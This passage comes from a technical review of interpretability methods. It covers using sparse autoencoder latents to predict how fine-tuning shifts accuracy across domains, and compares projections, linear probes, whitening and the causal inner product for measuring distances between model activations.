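The SAE might also fit the model less well after training. Chopra sensibly kept it fixed so that any change in the codes had to come from the activations. But fine-tuning can move activations into regions that the SAE never learned to reconstruct, and Chopra cites earlier work in which SAEs reconstructed activations less well after fine-tuning. Measuring the reconstruction error before and after training would have helped distinguish a change in the model's features from a poor fit.

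Chopra looked for the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. A few of these directions switched unusually many latents on or off. Chopra took the latents they affected most and sorted those latents by subject, using descriptions of each. Many had nothing obvious to do with the task. At layer 22, 4 of the 10 latents listed for MultiNLI concerned code, though a sample of 10 is too small to support much of a conclusion.

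Chopra's claim that safety training mostly changes earlier layers rests on the same small numbers. WildJailbreak had 30 "flipped" latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra listed ten latents for each unusual direction, so these totals reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many latents changed.

Chopra didn't measure how the fine-tuned models behaved, so we can't tell whether the model's answers changed most on the texts whose codes changed most. That comparison would show whether the changes in the codes are informative or come mainly from thresholds and poor fit.

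### Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

Training a model on one subject often makes it worse at others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict, before any training, how much each subject would be affected. To measure the actual changes in performance, they fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on LIMO, a set of 817 difficult maths problems with worked solutions, and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with questions from 14 domains. Accuracy in engineering fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in all three models, while accuracy in some other domains hardly changed.

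Their prediction, the SAE-based Transferability Score, starts from the idea that showing a model worked examples in its prompt has a similar effect to training on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the original model on LIMO problems with and without two worked solutions in front, and recorded how much each latent's activation changed. Let $a_j(x)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on problem $x$, and $a_j(c, x)$ its activation when the examples $c$ come first. The score uses the set $T$ of the 100 latents with the largest average squared change,

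$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(a_j(c, x) - a_j(x))^2\big]$$

The next step measures how strongly these latents respond to another domain, such as law. Zhang and colleagues put five worked examples $c'$ from that domain in front of its questions and added up the squared changes in the chosen latents only:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\sum_{j \in T} \big(a_j(c', x') - a_j(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

The score is the squared distance between two SAE codes, restricted to a chosen set of latents. If a domain's examples strongly affect the latents that the maths examples affected, the score is high and the method predicts a large change in performance. A simpler version adds up the activations of the chosen latents on the domain's questions.

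Across domains, the score's correlation with the size of the change in accuracy was 0.81 for Llama 3 8B, 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 for Gemma 2 9B. The simpler version's correlations varied more, at 0.71, 0.90 and 0.60. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on programming problems or on conversations about health instead, the main version's correlations were 0.77 and 0.71.

For Qwen trained on LIMO, they also compared the score with several alternatives.

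| Predictor | Needs the fine-tuned model | Correlation with change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | no | 0.03 |
| Probe on all SAE latents | no | 0.08 |
| Similarity of raw activations between the domain and the training data | no | 0.11 |
| Similarity of raw activations before and after fine-tuning | yes | 0.61 |
| Score from 100 selected latents | no | 0.79 |

The second row is the most useful for choosing a similarity measure. Converting the activations into SAE codes made almost no difference when the predictor used all the latents. Only the score from selected latents worked well. The correlation dropped when Zhang and colleagues used latents that had changed less in the first step, which is further evidence that the selection matters.

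The probes were perhaps bound to fail, though. A probe has to learn from examples how activations relate to changes in accuracy, and MMLU-Pro has only 14 domains. With thousands of inputs and so few examples, it could easily do badly even if the activations contained the necessary information. The similarity between a domain and the training data is a fairer baseline because it needs no fitting. It is also the measure closest to the one Kwon and colleagues used to predict which prompts bring back a trained behaviour. It worked very well for them and hardly at all here, so its value seems to depend a lot on what it is used to predict.

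The fourth row is relevant to Chopra's result. The amount of change in a domain's raw activations during fine-tuning was moderately informative about the amount of change in its accuracy. Small differences between raw cosines can be useful even if the cosines all stay high.

### How far these correlations can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations only on the domains with the largest and smallest changes in accuracy. Leaving out the middle usually raises a correlation, because the extremes are easier to tell apart, and it also leaves few data points. With eight domains, a correlation of 0.78 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.96. They report much smaller uncertainties, around 0.01 to 0.03, but these describe variation between repeated runs and don't account for the small number of domains.

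A single domain can also strongly affect the correlation. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 9.3 points in engineering and by 3.7 in the next most affected domain, so a score that did little more than single out engineering could reach a high correlation. The gap between 0.61 and 0.79 in the table could therefore easily be chance. With eight domains and independent errors, even the gap between 0.11 and 0.79 would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The similar results for three models and three training sets support the finding more than any single correlation does.

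The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction. This matters little for LIMO, since accuracy fell in nearly every domain, but it would matter for training that helps some subjects and harms others. To predict whether a model would become more or less likely to refuse harmful requests, a researcher would need the direction as well.

The evidence is better for the first step, which predicts the latents that fine-tuning will change. Of the 100 latents that changed most with worked examples in the prompt, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning on LIMO. In an SAE with 28,672 latents, two random sets of 100 would share less than one latent on average. Any kind of prompt would produce some overlap, because latents with large activations tend to have large changes. But a language model classified 93% of the selected latents as mathematical. When Zhang and colleagues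 took 100 latents about maths and 100 about code, 63 of the maths latents but only 7 of the code latents were among the 500 that changed most.

Setting the most-changed latents to zero also sharply reduced the model's accuracy on maths problems, whereas removing random latents did not. However, most latents are inactive on any given problem, so removing random ones will often change nothing, which weakens this control. A better comparison would have been to remove latents that were equally active but had not changed during fine-tuning.

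The score predicted changes in accuracy poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers. The prompt examples no longer identified the right latents. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the latents that had changed during reinforcement learning, the correlation became strong again. That version requires the trained model, so it can't be used to predict changes before training, but it can save the work of testing the model on every domain.

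Sparser SAEs tended to give better predictions. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was 0.78 with an average of 13 active latents and 0.65 with 109, though differences of this size are uncertain with so few domains. Bolik and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents did better. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because having more latents allows finer distinctions when comparing whole active sets, while a score based on selected latents depends on each one being specific.

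Zhang and colleagues come close to directly comparing how well raw distance and SAE similarity predict a behavioural outcome, but two comparisons are missing. The first would apply their final formula to all the latents instead of 100, which would measure the benefit of selection without a probe. The second would make a similar selection in the raw activations. They did select the raw coordinates that changed most, and found that the examples in the prompt predicted these less well than they predicted latents. But single coordinates are a weak baseline, since many are polysemantic. A stronger baseline would take the average difference between raw activations with and without the maths examples, and measure how far each domain's own examples move the activations along that direction. If this baseline, which requires no SAE, predicted the changes in accuracy as well as the 100 latents did,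 the benefit would come from measuring the relevant direction and not from the sparse code.

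## Measuring one feature or reweighting the whole vector

A researcher who already knows which feature matters can measure how far apart two activations are along that feature's direction alone. This requires labelled examples of the feature but no SAE. If they can't single out one feature, they can keep the whole vector and change how much each direction counts toward the distance.

### Projecting onto one direction

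The projection of an activation onto the target's direction $w_t$, which has length 1, is the single number $w_t \cdot h$. Under the linear sparse-feature model, the projections of two inputs differ by

$$w_t \cdot (h - h') = D_t + \sum_{i \neq t} D_i\,(w_i \cdot w_t)$$

Every background feature on which the inputs differ adds its own $D_i^2$ to a squared distance. Projecting onto the target's direction removes this aggregation, but a background feature still interferes to the extent that its direction overlaps with the target's. If the directions were orthogonal, the background features would contribute nothing.

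In the example with inputs A, B and C, A and B differ in the target and 20 background features. The target contributes 1 to the projection, and each background feature adds a random term with variance 1/1,000. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/1000}$, or 0.14, compared with 0.92 for the squared distance. Interference makes A look closer to B than to C in roughly 1 case in 40,000 with the projection, compared with about 18% with the whole-vector distance.

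The number of differing background features also affects the projection much less than the squared distance. The projection's noise grows with the square root of that number and, in 1,000 dimensions, reaches the size of the target's contribution at about 1,000 differing features. With the squared distance, the noise reaches that size at about 22.

These figures assume random overlaps. Suppose we want to measure a malicious persona, and one prompt is a harmless crime story. If ten crime-story features each overlap with the persona's direction by 0.1, they together add 1 to the projection, as much as the persona itself would. Averaging over more crime stories would not remove this error, because it has the same sign every time.

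### Finding the direction

The simplest way to estimate the direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects activations from examples with the target and examples without it, and subtracts one average from the other. If the target has strength 1 whenever it is present, the result is

$$\bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-} = w_t + \sum_{i \neq t} \delta_i\, w_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is how much stronger background feature $i$ is, on average, in the examples with the target.

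If 60% of the malicious prompts are rude but only 20% of the harmless ones are, the estimated direction includes 0.4 of the rudeness direction. A rude malicious prompt and a polite one then differ by 0.4 along the estimated direction, even if all the true feature directions are orthogonal. Matching the two sets on rudeness would fix this, but researchers can only match on the confounders they think of.

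Random differences between the two sets are less of a problem. Suppose there are 72 examples of each kind, and each has 20 background features drawn from a very large pool. The leftover background lengthens the estimated direction, and the noise in the A–B comparison rises from 0.14 to about 0.18.

A linear probe uses the same labels but learns weights that classify the examples as well as possible, so it can avoid an overlapping feature that the difference in means would pick up. The earlier directions for "cat" and "happy" are 60 degrees apart. If happiness is equally common in both sets, the difference in means gives exactly the cat direction, and making a text happy raises its cat score by 0.5. The score from the cat probe in the earlier example would not change.

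A probe can't filter out the interference for every feature in a crowded layer. With 100,000 equally common features in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the best possible probe has only about 1% less noise variance than plain projection. A probe helps much more when a few common features cause most of the interference.

Probes also pick up correlations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, where a probe for language could learn to use gender, or the reverse.

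*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that a difference in means and a probe's weights respond differently to a change of coordinates. Picozzi's example multiplies one coordinate by 100 without changing the outputs. That coordinate's entry in the difference in means also becomes 100 times larger, so its contribution to the projection grows by a factor of 10,000. A refitted probe would have a weight 100 times smaller there, and its reading would stay the same. This is an argument for using probes in models with massive activations, though the usual penalty on large probe weights partly weakens it.

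### Labelled directions compared with SAE latents

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these methods detect 500 concepts in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that included it, and ordinary responses served as negative examples. The methods that needed labels had 144 examples per concept. The test set also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

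| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Much of the SAE's poor result in the last row seems to come from the descriptions used to choose its latents. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAE's own latents, which should have helped it, but the test texts match the descriptions, and a description may be wrong about what activates its latent. Choosing the latent with labels closed most of the gap. Wu and colleagues also point out that the descriptions are biased towards individual words over more abstract properties. The high score for word counts suggests that the test partly measures vocabulary, and a malicious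 persona may be harder to detect.

Safety researchers often look for rare features, and all the methods did worse when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference in means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE latent chosen by description.

The model doesn't necessarily use a direction that detects a concept well. Wu and colleagues also added each direction to the activations and rated how well the concept then appeared in the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference in means scored 0.239 and the probe only 0.098, although they were equally good at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A projection distance can therefore reliably detect that two inputs differ in the target without showing that the difference affects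 behaviour.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave SAEs a better chance by combining many latents. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

Most of their tests measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each task, they picked the best method on validation data and then measured its accuracy on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the extra option lowered average accuracy slightly.

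Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no average improvement when training sets had as few as two examples or when one class was rare. They also compared one SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression on data with deliberately wrong labels, and the SAE probe did no better. SAEs might have been expected to help more with such poor data, because a few meaningful latents leave less room for overfitting.

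SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. A similarity measure built on that latent would treat an English text and its French translation as different.

Some earlier reports of an advantage for SAEs may reflect weak baselines. SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

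Neither study measured distances between pairs of inputs. However, a distance along one direction is the difference between two scores, so it depends on how well those scores track the target. These results are therefore a strong reason to try a labelled direction before an SAE latent when the target is known. Both studies tested only particular SAEs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a perfect list of the model's features might give only a mild advantage in probing, so their results don't show that SAE latents are meaningless.

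### Changing the weights of the whole vector

Projection requires a known target. A more general approach keeps the whole difference $v = h - h'$ and chooses a matrix $M$ that sets how much each direction counts:

$$d^2 = v^\top M v$$

For Euclidean distance, $M$ is the identity matrix. For projection onto a direction $u$, it is $u u^\top$, and a sum of such terms measures several known features at once. The output-based metrics described earlier also have this form, but their $M$ changes from input to input.

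Whitening sets $M = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over a large sample of inputs. It divides out the variance in every direction, whereas standardisation does so only for individual coordinates. If there is no superposition, the feature directions are linearly independent and span the space, and the features vary independently, the result is

$$v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v = \sum_i \frac{D_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

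where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s coefficient. All interference disappears, even if the directions overlap. Aggregation remains, with more weight on rare features. For coefficients of 0 or 1, a difference in a feature present in 1% of inputs counts about 25 times as much as one in a feature present in half of them. That helps if the target is rare, but every other rare feature gets the same boost.

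Superposition removes most of this benefit. With 100,000 equally common features in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the variance in every direction is within about 20% of the average, so whitening changes the distances as little as standardisation did.

Whitening should help more when a few directions dominate, as with massive activations or a group of features for one subject. But it also magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, including any that contain mostly noise. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data. In 4,096 dimensions, it has 8.4 million distinct entries, and it can't be inverted unless the sample contains more than 4,096 activations.

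### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose $M$ from the model's output weights instead. At the last layer, the score of token $y$ is $h \cdot \gamma_y$, where $\gamma_y$ is that token's row in the final weight matrix. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma_y$ with $A\gamma_y$ and every $h$ with $A^{-\top}h$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the distances, as Picozzi's rescaling does.

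To choose among the possible distances, they require that concepts which can vary freely have orthogonal directions. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that a random word's value on one such concept is uncorrelated with its value on another. Many inner products satisfy these conditions, and they use the simplest:

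$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

This amounts to whitening the token vectors, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes. Activations transform in the opposite way, by $A^{-\top}$, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses. The corresponding choice for the distance between two activations is therefore $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, not its inverse:

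$$d^2 = v^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\, v = \mathrm{Var}_y(\gamma_y \cdot v)$$

The right-hand side is the variance, over the whole vocabulary, of how much each token's score changes. It is the earlier Fisher-information formula with every token treated as equally likely.

That is a poor approximation for a model that gives most of its probability to a few tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and a difference between two activations raises one token's score by 5, increasing its probability from 1% to about 60%. This adds only 0.0008 to the squared distance. Raising the scores of 1,000 tokens by 5 adds 0.76, even if those tokens are all so unlikely that the output barely changes.

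Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, except for groups of related concepts such as verb forms and languages. Adding the male-to-female direction, suitably transformed, made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't affect "King" relative to "king". The lack of effect on capitalization depends on the near-orthogonality, because the change in the odds of "King" over "king" is proportional to the causal inner product between the male-to-female and capitalization directions.

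*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening would make most directions nearly orthogonal anyway. It used new sets of words to repeat experiments from a follow-up paper on Gemma-2B, which had applied the same transformation. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the same pattern, as did an untrained output matrix.

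The objection convincingly rules out orthogonality as evidence that the inner product has captured meaning, but it doesn't explain why related concepts formed groups. Neither side tested whether the resulting distance between two prompts predicts anything about behaviour. Park and colleagues also say they don't address intermediate layers, where researchers usually measure distances.

Three of the same researchers have since moved away from a fixed $M$. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two activations should count as close when they give similar output distributions, and that no flat geometry can capture this. Their example uses CLIP, a model that matches text to images. At the midpoint between the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog", CLIP favours a picture of a black-and-white dog. Averaging the two output distributions instead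 keeps both original dogs likely. Any fixed $M$ gives the same midpoint as Euclidean distance, so changing $M$ can't fix this.

Where the researcher records the vectors also matters. Attention layers compare query vectors with key vectors, and Yao and colleagues show that one can transform the queries by almost any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's output. The distance between two keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice. This transformation doesn't affect the main activations that pass from layer to layer. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its distances are still facts about that model. Those distances are useful if they predict the model's behaviour, but a general claim would need to hold across training runs.

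### Fitting the weights to data

A researcher can also learn $M$ from examples of pairs that should be close or far apart. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths did this for image networks in 2018, fitting one weight per coordinate to people's ratings of how similar two pictures were. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) addresses similarity as people judge it at several levels, from fine detail to broad category.

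One weight per coordinate gives a diagonal $M$, which, like standardisation, can't separate features that are spread over all the coordinates. A full matrix can do better, but it has millions of free entries. A compromise is to learn a small number $r$ of directions and set

$$M = \sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j u_j^\top$$

This is a sum of squared projections onto directions that the researcher didn't have to name. It could work well for a behaviour that depends on several features.

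The data used to fit the weights determine what the distance predicts. Weights fitted to human ratings should predict human ratings, but inputs that look alike to people can need opposite answers, as the chemical-safety questions showed. To predict behaviour, the researcher would need pairs with a measured behavioural relation, which take a lot of work to collect. With as few examples as the 14 domains in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even a diagonal $M$ would overfit. Such a method needs testing on prompts and behaviours not used in the fitting.

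### When the feature is unknown

All the methods that use labels require someone to decide what to label. A researcher who suspects that two groups of prompts differ in some unexpected way can't build a projection for that difference, but an SAE provides thousands of candidate latents at once.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE latent that separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it was most active. But a single probe combines all the differences it uses to tell the groups apart, while SAE latents can separate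 several of those differences.

The number of features SAEs can cover is a weaker argument for them than it used to be. Wu and colleagues report that each synthetic example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. They trained a labelled direction for every concept in a list of that size, and adding a concept doesn't require retraining the others. However, the list came from descriptions of SAE latents, so an SAE can still suggest candidate features, and labelled examples can then provide a better direction for each one.

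| Method | What the researcher needs beforehand | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto one direction | the target and labelled examples | aggregation of background features | overlap with the target; correlated features in the labels |
| Whitening | many unlabelled activations | dominance of high-variance directions; all overlap only without superposition | aggregation; most random interference in crowded layers |
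| Causal inner product | the output weights | dependence on the choice of coordinates at the last layer | aggregation; the effect of current token probabilities |
| Fitted weights | many pairs with known similarity | differences that don't help to predict that similarity | interference; overfitting |
| Selected SAE latents | a trained SAE and a way to choose latents | aggregation of unselected latents | split, absorbed or missing features; encoder errors |
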